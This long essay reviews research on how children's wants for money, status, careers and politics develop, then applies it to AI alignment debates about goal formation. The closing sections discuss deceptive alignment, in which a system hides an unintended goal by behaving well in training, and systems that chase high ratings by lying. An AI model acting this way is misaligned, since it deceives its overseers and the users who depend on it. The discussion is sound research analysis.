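Jahoda did not ask his young traders whether they wanted to be rich, and their answers would have been hard to interpret. A child who sells onions learns about profit, but she also handles more money than other children and sees more often what it buys. Both accounts predict that she will want money more, the gradual account because of these rewards and the concept-gated account because of what she has learned about profit. Her family is probably also short of money, which could make her want it whether or not she understands profit. Comparing her with a sibling who stays at home would at least hold family income constant. Separating the effect of the concept from the effect of the rewards would require teaching children about profit without letting them earn any.

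### Lessons in saving

Classroom lessons come closer to this, since they teach children about money without paying them. Michael Batty, J. Michael Collins and Elizabeth Odders-White published an experiment in 2015 in which some American fourth- and fifth-grade classes (mostly ages nine to eleven) received a short course in personal finance and others did not. Children who took the course knew more about money afterwards, and still did a year later. Their answers also showed somewhat more positive attitudes to saving and banks, and suggested that they were more likely to save.

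This is one of the few experiments in which researchers taught children about money and then asked about more than their knowledge. The results on attitudes are the least trustworthy, because a child who has just had several lessons on why saving is sensible knows which answer her teacher would like. Saving is better evidence, but the researchers had to rely largely on the children's own reports of it. Even a child who saves more may want the same things as before. If she learns that small sums add up to the price of a bicycle, she has found a better way to get a bicycle, as Ding's children found a better way to get candy.

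A much larger experiment in Brazil supports this reading. Miriam Bruhn and colleagues reported in 2016 on nearly 900 high schools, about half of which taught financial education. The students who received it saved and budgeted more, but they were also more likely to buy things on expensive credit. This makes more sense if they already wanted clothes and phones and had learned several ways to pay for them than if the lessons had made them want wealth.

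In Ghana, James Berry, Dean Karlan and Menno Pradhan (2018) tested two programmes for primary and junior high school pupils, each with a savings club. The children saved more at school, but mostly by moving savings from home. One programme taught only about finance, and children in it also worked more than children in neither programme. Working for money is a stronger sign of wanting it than saying that saving is good. The other programme, which added lessons on children's rights and responsibilities, didn't have this effect, but the difference between the two programmes could have been due to chance.

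None of these experiments is a fair test of whether a child needs the concept of money before she can want it. By nine or ten, most children in the interview studies already understood that people pass money on and that it buys nearly anything, so the lessons added details about banks and budgets to a concept they already had. A better test would start at about five, with children who still think people pay to be polite, and teach only some of them why a shopkeeper accepts a coin. The researchers could then see whether the children who were taught would trade a toy they liked for coins without having anything particular in mind to buy.

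### Puberty and the wish for respect

Puberty may change how much children want something without teaching them anything. Girls usually start between about eight and thirteen, and boys between about nine and fourteen, so a class of twelve-year-olds who have had the same lessons includes some who have nearly finished growing and some who haven't started puberty. If the more physically mature ones care more about status, a new concept is unlikely to be the whole reason.

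Most of the evidence, however, concerns how much standing adolescents have rather than how much they want. Benoist Schaal, Richard Tremblay and colleagues (1996) studied thirteen-year-old boys. Those whom unfamiliar peers judged socially dominant had more testosterone than those judged less dominant. But boys who had often been physically aggressive between the ages of six and twelve had less testosterone than boys with no such history, so the link between testosterone and dominance doesn't look like a simple continuation of childhood aggression. Winning a contest can itself raise testosterone, however, and others may give way to a boy who grows early because he is big. Either could produce the link without changing what he wants.

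Richard Rowe and colleagues (2004) found that the link between testosterone and behaviour also depends on a boy's friends. Among American boys whose friends were often in trouble, those with more testosterone behaved worse. Among boys with better-behaved friends, those with more testosterone were more often leaders. One explanation is that the hormone strengthens a general wish for status, and each boy learns from his friends how to get it. That would fit the mixed account, although Rowe's team measured the boys' behaviour and not the wish.

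Doctors sometimes give hormones to adolescents whose puberty is late, which makes an experiment possible. Jordan Finkelstein, Elizabeth Susman and colleagues (1997) gave testosterone to boys and oestrogen to girls with late puberty for three months at a time, alternating with a placebo. Both sexes reported more physical aggression and more aggressive impulses at some doses. An adolescent understands the same things with the hormone as with the placebo, so the design separates the effects of hormones from those of concepts well. Unfortunately, the researchers asked about aggression, which is at most one way of seeking dominance, and not about wanting respect or rank.

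An experiment on adults measured something closer to status. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2018) gave 243 men either testosterone gel or a placebo and asked them to choose between brands of similar quality but different status. The men given testosterone preferred the higher-status brand more strongly than those given the placebo. Testosterone also made the men like products more when a description stressed prestige, but not when it stressed power or quality. The men had already understood prestige for years, so the result suggests that a wish for status can grow stronger within hours, without a new concept or a new reward. It may not apply to a twelve-year-old who is still learning what her classmates admire.

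In a 2018 review, David Yeager, Ronald Dahl and Carol Dweck applied this idea to teenagers. They argued that puberty makes adolescents more sensitive to whether others respect them and grant them status, and that this explains why many school programmes on health or bullying stop working in the middle teens. *Understanding the Dynamics of the Developing Adolescent Brain Through Team Science* cites the review for the claim that programmes for this age tend to fail when they ignore the wish for respect. For example, a fourteen-year-old may feel that an adult who explains why vegetables are good for her is treating her as a child.

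In an experiment published in 2016, Christopher Bryan, Yeager and colleagues tried to use the wish for respect to encourage healthy eating. Some American eighth-graders read ordinary advice about healthy eating. Others read about how food companies manipulate young people into eating junk food, which made refusing it look like a way to stand up to dishonest adults. The next day, the second group chose healthier snacks for a class celebration. The new information seems to have connected their existing wish for independence and respect to refusing junk food. In a later study, boys who had read similar material also bought less junk food in the school cafeteria for the rest of the school year, which is better evidence of a goal than a single choice of snacks. These experiments didn't compare more and less mature children of the same age, so they can't show that puberty made the message work.

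If puberty does strengthen the wish for status, neither simple account explains the change correctly. The gradual account attributes it to what a child has found rewarding, and the concept-gated account to what she has come to understand, but a girl could care more about her standing in June than in January without having learned anything relevant in between. The mixed account fits better because it separates the motive from its object, but it would still need revising, since it assumes the older motive stays constant. Dweck's theory, in which the need for status comes from earlier needs for acceptance and competence, doesn't by itself explain why that need should be stronger at thirteen than at nine.

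Hormones also can't explain why LaFontana and Cillessen's participants cared less about popularity after early adolescence, since a man of twenty has far more testosterone than a boy of twelve. The man may look for status elsewhere, for example at work. Puberty could have strengthened the desire for status in both of them, but we can't predict from puberty whose respect either will want.

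## Long-term and twin studies of how well childhood predicts adult goals

Nearly every child goes through puberty, so puberty alone can't explain why one girl grows up wanting to be rich and her best friend doesn't. Researchers who follow children into adulthood can check how two such girls differed before puberty. The three accounts differ on whether an early liking for coins, a broader wish to come out ahead, or neither should predict the later goal.

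### How to read a correlation

These studies mostly measure rank-order stability, which is how well people keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose everyone in a class cares far more about money at thirty than at ten, but the child who cared most still cares most, and so on down the list. Their rank order is perfectly stable although all of them have changed. Researchers express this stability as a correlation, r, which is 1 if the two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 if the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones.

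Suppose researchers rate 200 ten-year-olds on how hard they try to do well, rate them again at thirty, and find a correlation of 0.30. Of the 100 children who were above the median at ten, about 60 will be above it at thirty, against 50 if there were no connection at all. The other 40 will have dropped into the lower half. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, the share who stay above the median is

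1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. This gives 53 per cent for a correlation of 0.10, 67 per cent for 0.50 and 80 per cent for 0.80. In a large sample, a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that childhood has something to do with adult life, but it is a poor guide to what any one child will want.

Measurement error makes correlations look smaller than they are. Researchers can expect to observe the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of the differences in its scores that isn't due to error. If a teacher's rating has a reliability of 0.5 and an adult questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.47 will appear as 0.30. The choice of rater also matters. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared teachers' ratings of adolescents with the adolescents'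 ratings of themselves more than sixty years later, and with ratings by people who knew them at that later age. None of the positive correlations was significant. When the researchers allowed for differences between raters, their estimates rose above 0.2 for conscientiousness and for stability of moods.

Continuity is even harder to detect when it is heterotypic, meaning that one disposition produces different behaviour at different ages. A shy three-year-old hides behind her mother's legs, and a shy adult may avoid taking charge of a meeting. In Dunedin, New Zealand, researchers have followed about a thousand children since the 1970s. *Children's Behavioral Styles* reports that their behaviour as small children predicted their adult personalities, as described by themselves and by people who knew them. Avshalom Caspi and Phil Silva had already found in 1995 that those who were inhibited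 at three were less keen to lead others at eighteen. As with older motives, researchers have to name in advance the adult behaviour they expect.

### Striving to do well

The Fels Research Institute in Ohio ran one of the first studies long enough to compare children with the adults they became. *Birth to maturity* (Kagan and Moss, 1983; first published in 1962) describes how researchers assessed 89 children regularly from birth to adolescence and 71 of them again as adults. Moss and Kagan (1961) reported that those who strove most for achievement and recognition in their early school years tended to do so as young adults too.

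But the sample had only about 35 people of each sex, so a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65. It is also hard to tell from watching a boy practise the piano whether he wants to play well or to be admired for it, and only the wish to be admired is a wish for prestige. The evidence on dominance was weaker still. FABBS's obituary *In Memory Of… Jerome Kagan* notes that he and Moss didn't find strong support for lasting dominance or competitiveness.

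Kagan and Moss reported that aggressiveness was fairly stable in males and dependence in females, and they thought social expectations kept these traits in place. Johnson (2018), in *Correcting a Longstanding Misconception about Social Roles and Personality*, argues the opposite. If social pressure succeeded in making all boys aggressive, the gentle boys would catch up, and childhood behaviour would have few adult differences to predict. A high correlation between childhood and adult aggressiveness means that gentle boys tended to stay gentle despite the pressure.

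Johnson's reasoning also limits what a low correlation can show about money. Suppose all the children in a town came to want money by the same steps, first for sweets, then for outings and then for their friends' envy, until at thirty they all wanted it about equally. The gradual account would be true of every one of them, but how much they liked coins at five would not predict how much they wanted money at thirty. A low correlation is therefore evidence against the gradual account as an explanation of why people differ, but not as an explanation of a goal that nearly everyone acquires. To test the account as an explanation of a shared goal, researchers would need some children who had never cared about coins.

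The American psychologist David McClelland thought that people often can't report what motivates them, so he asked them to make up stories about ambiguous pictures and counted how often the characters tried to do something well, get close to somebody or influence others. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2005), in *An implicit motive perspective on competence*, call the motives revealed by such stories implicit motives. They cite a review in which story scores for achievement shared less than 3 per cent of their variance with questionnaire scores on the same subject (a correlation below about 0.17). In their view, implicit motives supply most of the energy for becoming good at something, and the motives people report determine what they try to become good at. This is close to the mixed account, with stories measuring the older motive and questionnaires measuring its current object.

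In 1983 McClelland and David Pilon traced 78 people in their early thirties whose mothers had described their upbringing to other researchers when the children were about five. Adults whose mothers had fed them on a schedule and toilet-trained them strictly wrote more about achievement. Kerpen (2025), in *Implicit Motives in Childhood and Adolescence*, adds that those whose mothers had tolerated aggressive and sexual behaviour wrote more about power. Toilet training in this group had typically begun at five to nine months, when babies have no concept of success. If the training caused the later motive, the motive began long before the children had the concepts that adults use to describe their goals.

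It is far from certain that the training caused this result. Schultheiss and Brunstein emphasise the punishment involved, which could teach a child to work hard to avoid failing. Kerpen attributes the same result to the child's pleasure in mastering a task. The mothers had answered questions about dozens of practices, and comparing that many practices with three motives will produce some correlations by chance. A driven mother might also be strict with her young children and pass on genes that make them driven. Later studies of independence training found no simple benefit in starting early. Children whose mothers demanded independence too soon were more afraid of failure, and those whose mothers demanded it late had weaker achievement motives.

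The result on power has some recent support. Kerpen followed children from middle to late childhood and found that those with more authoritarian parents had weaker power motives later, although this depended on how controlling the children felt their parents were. But story scores may not stay stable long enough to account for adult goals. *A Follow-Up Study on Achievement-Related Motivation and Behavior* tested young people in 1972 and again in 1978. Only test anxiety in males and fear of success in females were stable. Males who had been teenagers at the start kept their relative positions better than those who had been children.

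Elder and MacInnis (1983), in *Achievement Imagery in Women's Lives From Adolescence to Adulthood*, studied both the achievement motive and the future a girl had in mind, using archived long-term data on girls whose stories had been scored for achievement. What a girl with a strong achievement motive went on to do depended on the kind of life she valued, and some of these girls followed a path centred on social life and marriage. The motive alone would not have predicted whether a girl wanted a career. This fits what the mixed account predicts, but the girls grew up when many people expected women to put marriage first, so their options may have mattered as much as their wishes.

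### Upbringing and the wish for money

In a 1995 study, Tim Kasser, Richard Ryan and colleagues asked 140 eighteen-year-olds how important financial success was to them compared with accepting themselves, having close relationships and helping their community. Those who prioritized financial success more tended to have less nurturing mothers and to come from poorer backgrounds. Kasser and colleagues suggested that young people who haven't felt secure or valued look to money to make up for it.

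This explanation fits the mixed account, since a small child can want security years before she understands that savings could provide it. But the researchers measured upbringing, not the desire for security. A teenager from a poor family also has good practical reasons to care about money, whether or not her mother was warm. The measure compares financial success with other aims, so a boy who cares little about friendship or community will score high even if he isn't especially keen to be rich.

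The participants came from a long-running project in Rochester, New York, that had deliberately recruited many mothers with mental illness, so the links might be different in other families. In a sample of 140, a correlation as small as 0.17 is statistically significant. With a correlation of that size, about 55 of every 100 teenagers whose mothers were less nurturing than the median would prioritize money more than the median teenager does, so statistical significance alone doesn't show that upbringing matters much.

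### Childhood ambitions and adult jobs

Careers are easier to study because researchers can compare the job a child names with the job they have as an adult. In 1993 Ashton Trice and Nancy McClellan reanalysed data from an older long-term study and found that childhood aspirations predicted adult occupations better than chance. But predictions can be better than chance and still be wrong for most children. If 5% of girls who want to be vets become vets, compared with 0.5% of other girls, the first group is ten times as likely to become vets, but 95% of them still do something else.

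Ingrid Schoon (2001) used a study of people born in Britain in a single week of 1958 to compare the jobs they hoped for at sixteen with the jobs they had at 33. She concentrated on those who wanted to be scientists, engineers or health professionals. Teenagers who aimed at these professions were more likely to enter them, and their aspirations helped to predict this alongside school results, belief in their own ability and family background. One reason may be that British pupils choose at sixteen which subjects to continue. Pupils who want to be doctors keep studying chemistry, and equally able pupils who drop it can't easily switch to medicine at twenty.

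Schoon's participants already knew what scientists and doctors were, so her results can't show whether their ambitions grew out of earlier wants. The results do show that a goal can last once someone has it, which is consistent with all three accounts.

People's interests are more stable than their ambitions. Douglas Low and colleagues (2005) combined long-term studies that asked people aged twelve to forty which activities and kinds of work they liked. Interests were already moderately stable in early adolescence, with correlations somewhat above 0.5, and became much more stable around college age. They were also more stable than personality traits. In Gottfredson's theory, children only start matching jobs to their interests at about fourteen, but the interests seem to exist at least two years earlier.

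Commitments can change faster than interests. *Identity development and the transition to adulthood under polycrisis* followed young adults for about a year and found stability coefficients of only 0.42 to 0.49 for how far they had made commitments and identified with them. The comparison is rough because interests and commitments were measured with different questionnaires. Still, if a young woman's liking for work with animals is steadier than her commitment to any particular future, that liking should predict her eventual career better than the job she named at twelve.

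*Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* examined which of 677 intellectually gifted thirteen-year-olds had reached the top of a profession by age fifty. Whether their abilities and preferences at thirteen were mathematical and scientific or verbal and humanistic helped predict the kinds of career in which they excelled. A thirteen-year-old may prefer words to numbers before she has heard of many of the jobs that would suit her, and this preference is much less specific than a later goal such as becoming a judge.

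### Fearful preschoolers and conservative adults

Political goals are harder to test, since hardly any preschooler has political opinions. Researchers have instead looked at how adults' political views relate to their personalities as young children. *Venturing a 30-Year Longitudinal Study* (Block and Block, 2006) describes a project that followed children from nursery school in the Berkeley area of California. In another paper that year, Jack and Jeanne Block compared nursery teachers' descriptions of 95 of these children with the children's political views at 23. The more liberal adults had been energetic, self-reliant and rather dominating at three or four. The more conservative ones had been fearful, inhibited, indecisive and easily offended.

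The finding attracted attention partly because it was unflattering to conservatives. But Berkeley is one of the most left-wing places in the United States, so many of the "conservatives" may only have been less liberal than their neighbours. A child who stays conservative there is also unusual in a way she wouldn't be in a small town in Texas. The teachers described each child on a hundred characteristics. With 95 people, any correlation above about 0.20 counts as significant, and about five of the hundred would reach that level by chance.

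A larger study avoided some of these problems. R. Chris Fraley and colleagues (2012) used data on 708 American children from several parts of the country. Parents answered questions about raising children when their babies were a month old, and described the children's temperament at four and a half. At eighteen, those whose parents had held more authoritarian views about raising children were more conservative. Those who had been more fearful as children were also more conservative, though temperament explained only a small part of the differences in conservatism.

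A fearful four-year-old has no views on taxes or prisons, and her fearfulness is a way of reacting rather than a goal. It could still lead to conservative politics in several ways. She might want safety from early on and later support a party that promises order. She might avoid strangers and so hear few opinions except her parents'. Or she might have inherited her fearfulness from parents who were conservative for other reasons. Only in the first case does she apply an early motive to something new. To support that explanation, researchers would have to measure how much she wanted safety and show that this predicted her politics better than how easily she was frightened.

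Studies of income have the same difficulty. Scientific American's *A Simple Test Predicts What Kindergartners Will Earn as Adults* reports that children whose kindergarten teachers rated them as inattentive earned less at 33 to 35, while kind and helpful children earned more. But being kind in kindergarten doesn't show that a child wants a high income. *Student characteristics and behaviors at age 12 predict occupational success* (2015) found that responsible and studious twelve-year-olds had more successful careers at 52, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence and family background. Breaking rules and defying parents also predicted career outcomes. These studies also measured achievement rather than goals, and a person can earn a lot without aiming to, because they are good at a job they love.

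Mastery motivation, a child's drive to do things well, is a better candidate for an early motive. *Personality Stability*, a textbook section, describes research by Rebecca Shiner and colleagues in which this drive at ages eight to twelve predicted achievement at work twenty years later. Even so, the same drive could lead to different adult goals. A child who works hard at model aeroplanes could grow up to pursue success as a lawyer, a well-kept garden or both.

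### What twins can show

Parents' political views predict their children's politics better than the children's temperament does. In 1965 M. Kent Jennings and colleagues questioned a national sample of American high-school seniors and their parents. The correlation between parents and children was about 0.47 for party support but only about 0.12 for cynicism about politics. Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers (2009) later compared the seniors with their own children and found a similar pattern. Parents passed on their views most successfully when they cared about politics and the subject came up often. Young people who had learned their politics this way also changed their minds less as adults.

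Since parents pass on genes as well as opinions, researchers use twins to separate the two. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time. Ahlskog and Brännlund (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Patrimonial Voting*, explain how researchers use this to divide the differences between people into three parts. A is the part due to genes, C the part due to surroundings that make twins more alike, such as their parents' opinions, and E everything else, including errors of measurement. The correlations between twins should then be

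r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives A, the heritability. If the correlation for conservatism at age 15 is 0.60 in both kinds of twin, A is 0, C is 0.60 and E is the remaining 0.40. If at age 25 the correlation is still 0.60 for identical twins but has fallen to 0.40 for fraternal twins, A is 0.40 and C is 0.20.

The calculation assumes that the surroundings that affect the trait are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If friends and teachers treat identical twins more alike, and this makes their politics more alike, the calculation will wrongly count that added similarity as genetic. But people also tend to marry someone with similar politics, so fraternal twins probably share more than half of the genetic variation that affects politics. This makes genes look less important, and the home more important,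 than they are. Heritability describes a population rather than a person, so a heritability of 0.40 doesn't mean that two-fifths of a woman's conservatism comes from her genes.

### Leaving home

In 1997 Lindon Eaves and colleagues compared the conservatism of twins of many ages and found almost exactly the pattern in the example. Until about twenty, identical twins were hardly more alike than fraternal twins, so family environment seemed to explain most of the similarity. After that, fraternal twins became less alike while identical twins did not. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) similarly found that the shared environment had the most influence in middle and late adolescence, and that a substantial genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home.

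Much of this evidence compares different twins at different ages. People who were sixty in the 1980s had grown up in the Depression, so their politics might differ from a teenager's for reasons other than age. Researchers also can't ask a nine-year-old everything they ask an adult, so they could mistake the effect of different questions for a change in the causes.

If the change is real, it suggests that many teenagers hold political opinions mainly because their parents do, and start to choose for themselves when they move out. Long-standing dispositions, such as fearfulness or a dislike of being told what to do, could then help determine which views they find attractive, which would fit the mixed account. The timing is harder to explain on the concept-gated account, because the young people Adelson interviewed could already reason about laws and institutions at about fifteen. They might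 need a few more years to learn what the parties stand for, but that wouldn't explain why it matters whether they have left home.

A gradualist can accept these results too. Adults choose their friends, studies and jobs partly because of traits that genes influence, and then learn from the people they meet. Two bookish identical twins might both go to university, make left-wing friends and move to the left. This would count as a genetic influence in a twin study, although each twin learned her politics through ordinary rewards such as her friends' approval. We therefore can't tell from heritability whether a goal existed in some form from birth or developed from experience.

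Some writers have traced political attitudes further back, to how parents treat small children. They propose that harsh parenting makes people see the world as dangerous and turn to authority, while cold parenting makes them see it as a competition and want their own group on top. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, tested these ideas on Norwegian twins with an average age of 65, including 708 complete pairs. They measured authoritarianism, social dominance orientation and how secure people felt in close relationships. Their best model included an effect of the shared home for authoritarianism but not for social dominance orientation.

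If cold parenting made people want their group to dominate others, twins raised by the same cold parents should both tend to want this, whether they were identical or fraternal. The result counts against that theory, though less so if the parents treated the twins very differently. The participants were also in their fifties or older, so the influence of their childhood homes could have faded.

### Does personality come first?

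A disposition that appears before a political view need not have caused it. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* (Hatemi and Verhulst, 2015) tested whether people whose personalities changed also changed their politics. The study used two groups of Australian twins and their siblings. The first began with 7,610 adults in 1980, of whom 5,904 answered again about ten years later. The second began with 1,061 people aged about 16 to 19, and the researchers questioned 300 pairs of twins from this group again after about ten years.

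Changes in personality didn't predict changes in political attitudes, though they should have if becoming more open to experience makes people more liberal. Attitudes were often more stable than the traits supposed to produce them. Hatemi and Verhulst concluded that personality and politics are related mainly because some of the same genes influence both. The relationship is also weak, with the largest correlations typically between 0.2 and 0.3 for the most widely used set of traits. Even these may be inflated, because the standard measure of openness includes questions about liberal and conservative values.

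This challenges the idea that the fearful children in the Berkeley study became conservative because they were fearful. The same genes may have made them timid at four and conservative at 23, without the timidity affecting their politics. But Hatemi and Verhulst's youngest participants were already about sixteen. A fearful child could have come to prefer familiar people and rules at six, and kept that preference even if she grew bolder in her twenties. Her early temperament would then have shaped her politics, even though later changes in it had no effect.

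Ahlskog and Brännlund used identical twins to test whether adults take up political goals that suit their current interests. Richer people are more likely to vote for right-wing parties and oppose taxes on wealth, perhaps because they have more to lose. The researchers compared Swedish identical twins in their fifties and sixties whose wealth differed. Since the twins had the same genes and usually the same upbringing, the richer one should have been further to the right if money itself made the difference. The link between wealth and right-wing views was much weaker within twin pairs than among unrelated people. Most of this gap seemed to come from the environment the twins had shared, and a smaller part from their genes. Family upbringing may therefore largely explain both why some Swedes are wealthy and why they want lower taxes.

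## How arguments about AI use the human case

AI developers want to know what a system will aim for once it is more capable, much as a researcher might want to know which five-year-olds will care about money at thirty, but the developers have more reason to find out early. If a goal such as gaining power grows out of simpler aims, developers can look for those aims in weaker systems and change the training. If a system cannot form the goal until it has learned the relevant concept, it might by then be capable enough to realise that its developers would object, and to hide the goal.

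### Goals made out of concepts

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an agent can form goals out of whatever concepts it has, and that those goals will extend to new situations as the concepts do. He was trying to explain how a system could acquire goals much larger than its training tasks. Nobody can train a system on thousands of complete careers as a chief executive, so training won't directly select for plans that last decades. Evolution didn't select people for caring about the next century either, yet some people spend their lives trying to change the whole world through science, business or politics.

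Ngo suggested, for example, that a system rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might acquire the goal of having as many resources as possible, and keep that goal outside the simulation. Systems that compete in a small game might keep trying to outdo each other when there is far more to compete for. This is like the girl who always wanted to come out ahead of her brothers. Developers who watched the small game could notice the competitiveness, but to predict what the systems would later compete for, they would have to know which concepts the systems were going to acquire. Ngo admitted that this looks intractable.

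Ngo was also cautious about the human evidence. People earn and save money partly because they have worked out that it is useful, but evolution may also have given them a drive towards power itself. Human ambition is therefore a poor guide to how much power a mind without that drive would seek. Ngo thought that the abilities to plan far ahead and to care about large-scale outcomes don't come automatically with intelligence, and that training has to develop them. On this view, a system could answer difficult questions about wealth without wanting wealth itself.

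### The child and the juice

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who also work on AI alignment, proposed a more detailed account in 2022, which they called shard theory. Their main example is a baby who likes juice. When she drinks some, the reward strengthens whatever she was doing just before, such as grabbing the pouch in front of her. Later it strengthens turning round to look for a pouch, and later still, working out where one might be. She ends up with a group of tendencies that become active when juice is nearby or she is thinking about it. Turner and Pope call such a group a shard. When the child plans, her shards in effect compete to influence her choice, and the juice shard makes her more likely to choose plans that would lead to juice.

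This is close to what Gay and Hartley said about money, except that reward shapes what the child wants without necessarily becoming what she wants. As she learns more about the world, her shards become about things in it, such as the juice in the fridge or, much later, her own health. An adult who wants to be healthy may take a route home that avoids the sweet shop, even though sweets would be more rewarding. Shard theory can therefore explain why most people don't devote themselves to pleasure, even though pleasure shaped what they want.

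Turner and Pope also argued that genes can't attach a desire directly to an abstract concept. Genes can build circuits that respond to sweetness, but each brain has to learn the concept of death for itself, and probably won't store it in a place that genes could specify in advance. If that is right, nobody is born wanting wealth as such. In a later proposal for training a system to make diamonds, Turner suggested first making sure the system had the concept of a diamond, then rewarding it in situations chosen to build a goal around that concept. So although shard theory is mostly a gradual account, it requires the concept to exist before the goal can be about diamonds rather than, say, shiny things.

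The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory gives genes too small a role. He cited a review of twin studies covering nearly 18,000 traits, with an average heritability of 0.49, and research that puts the heritability of political values at about 0.40. He argued that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience shapes everything else, genetic influence should shrink as children grow up. Yet the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and the twin studies of conservatism also found more genetic influence after people left home. Miller also thought the argument about concepts would wrongly rule out other things genes can do, such as building a spine or a retina without a finished one to copy from.

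Defenders of shard theory answered the point about heritability by noting that skill at mathematics is probably heritable too, though our ancestors can hardly have evolved a circuit for algebra. Genes might make some parts of the brain learn faster, or wire them slightly differently at the start. The same could be true of politics, so a heritability of 0.40 is compatible with people learning their politics entirely through reward. Miller's point about timing is harder to answer. Some heritable preferences, such as those about mates, appear only at puberty, and a theory in which genes have their effect before birth has to explain the delay. It would also have to explain why the wish for respect grows stronger at puberty, if it does.

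A 2024 review compared shard theory with research on learning and the brain to see whether it is true of people. The reviewers thought it described conditioning fairly well but neglected other kinds of learning. Conditioning can teach a child to reach for juice without the child forming any concept of it. An adult who sees a carton in the office fridge may want it but leave it alone because it belongs to a colleague. The reviewers also thought that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others tell or show them rather than from their own rewards. A teenager might hear a talk about factory farming and join a campaign the next day, before campaigning has brought her any reward. Turner and Pope could reply that approval had already taught her to listen to people like the speaker. That may be true, but if any past approval can count as the explanation, the theory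 no longer predicts which cause she will join.

### Understanding first, wanting second

In 2023 David Wheaton argued that the order in which a system acquires concepts and goals determines whether it will become deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned system has a goal its developers didn't intend, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that they won't change that goal. Many people who worry about AI think this is one of the most likely ways it could lead to disaster. Wheaton estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that deceptive alignment would arise by default in the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

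Wheaton's argument starts from how developers train language models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. This stage does not encourage long-term goals, because each prediction is scored separately, but the model does acquire concepts such as following instructions and treating people ethically. Developers then reward it for the behaviour they want. The training method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the network that improve its performance on the current examples. If the model already has a concept of what its developers want, Wheaton argued, the easiest change is to connect its behaviour to that concept. Building a goal around a proxy would be harder, and would reduce the model's reward whenever the proxy and the intended goal required different actions.

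Examples of that kind serve the same purpose as the board-game token and the dull banknote did for the girl with the coins. Wheaton considered it dangerous for a system to learn in the reverse order, first acquiring a proxy goal, such as making a score go up, and later learning what its developers want. The system could then use that understanding to please them while keeping its old goal.

One reader objected that a system could represent its developers' aim perfectly as a fact about the world without using it to choose between plans. This is Hume's objection again. Wheaton's argument therefore depends on training to get the system to use the aim when choosing. Training plausibly would if the examples were varied enough, but having the concept beforehand doesn't guarantee it.

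Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes forecasts about AI, asked why the same thing doesn't happen to people. The brain presumably also adjusts its connections in response to reward. If early understanding were enough to direct a learner's goals at what is being rewarded, we could teach small children about the reward circuitry in their brains, and they would grow up, go to college and live for the sake of reward. Hardly anyone would expect that. Kokotajlo considered two replies, that some people do live only for their own happiness and that infants start pursuing goals before they can understand reward. He didn't think either was strong.

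The reply about infants seems better than he allowed. By the time a child can follow a lesson about dopamine, she has wanted food, company and her parents' approval for years. She wanted things before she understood reward, which is the order Wheaton thought dangerous, so if his argument is right, we should expect her to be indifferent to the lesson. Kokotajlo's example is a good objection to the idea that learning what trained you will make you want it. But it isn't evidence about a learner that understood its training before it wanted anything, because no child is in that position.

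Kokotajlo also doubted that developers would reward what they intended to. Human raters have biases and sometimes prefer a flattering false answer to a true one. A system that understood this could come to aim for high ratings. Wheaton had set such systems aside because they pursue reward directly instead of hiding some other goal, but they might still lie to people.

On children, Wheaton replied that people wrote the code for gradient descent, but nobody knows how humans learn values. Parents don't write down a training goal and score their daughter against it. Some people change their values quickly after reading about a philosophy, which he thought didn't look much like small adjustments to reward. He suggested consulting someone who studies how human values form. Such a person could describe MacIntyre's chess player and Callard's music student, but psychologists don't agree on the mechanism.

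### Whether a rough goal gets refined

Kokotajlo thought the disagreement came down to how much a system has to understand before it forms a goal. Early in training, a system might have only a crude concept, X, such as "reward over the next hour or so". Later it could understand a precise version, X′, which specifies what counts as reward and how much less a delayed reward is worth. If the system's goal is in effect "X, whatever that turns out to mean", the goal will become X′ as its understanding improves. But the system might instead keep the crude version, or refine it in a way nobody intended. Kokotajlo didn't know how complicated a mind would have to be to leave the meaning of its goal open.

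Wheaton answered that the system only has to aim at its best current estimate of what its developers want, and doesn't need to represent "whatever that turns out to mean". As long as it has no separate concept of the real target, it can't detect a difference between its estimate and that target, so it has nothing to conceal. When its estimate is wrong, it loses reward, and the smallest useful change is to improve the estimate. Making it deceptive would require adding a second concept of the developers' aim. A system whose goal was to make paperclips, by contrast, would already have separate concepts of its own goal and its developers' goal.

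Children seem to do both of the things Kokotajlo described. An eight-year-old who plans to go to university because everyone in her family goes has a goal that depends on what university turns out to be, but this may not be true of a nine-year-old who wants to be a lawyer. If she still wants to be one after learning that most lawyers spend their days reading contracts, her goal has changed to fit her more accurate concept of a lawyer. If she takes up acting instead, because actors get to wear costumes and make speeches, she has kept her crude goal and learned that law was a poor way to achieve it. Most childhood ambitions don't last, but the studies that compared them with adult jobs didn't record which of these had happened.

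Correcting an AI system's mistakes will improve its goal if the system behaves like the university-bound girl, but if it behaves like the future actress, the corrections may only teach it that its developers want something else.

### A forecast that cites careers and ideologies

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, drew on the human case to predict the goals of Agent-3, an imaginary future system that can do a research engineer's work. He began with an experiment in which a small network learned to find cheese in mazes that always had it near the top right-hand corner. When the experimenters later put the cheese somewhere else, the network went past it and headed for the corner. He wrote that something similar seems to have happened to people. Evolution selected them for passing on their genes, and reward shaped their learning, but most of them care about other things, such as their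 reputation, their career, honesty or making the world a better place. He presumed that these became goals because the concepts were easy to notice and because pursuing them usually brought reward.

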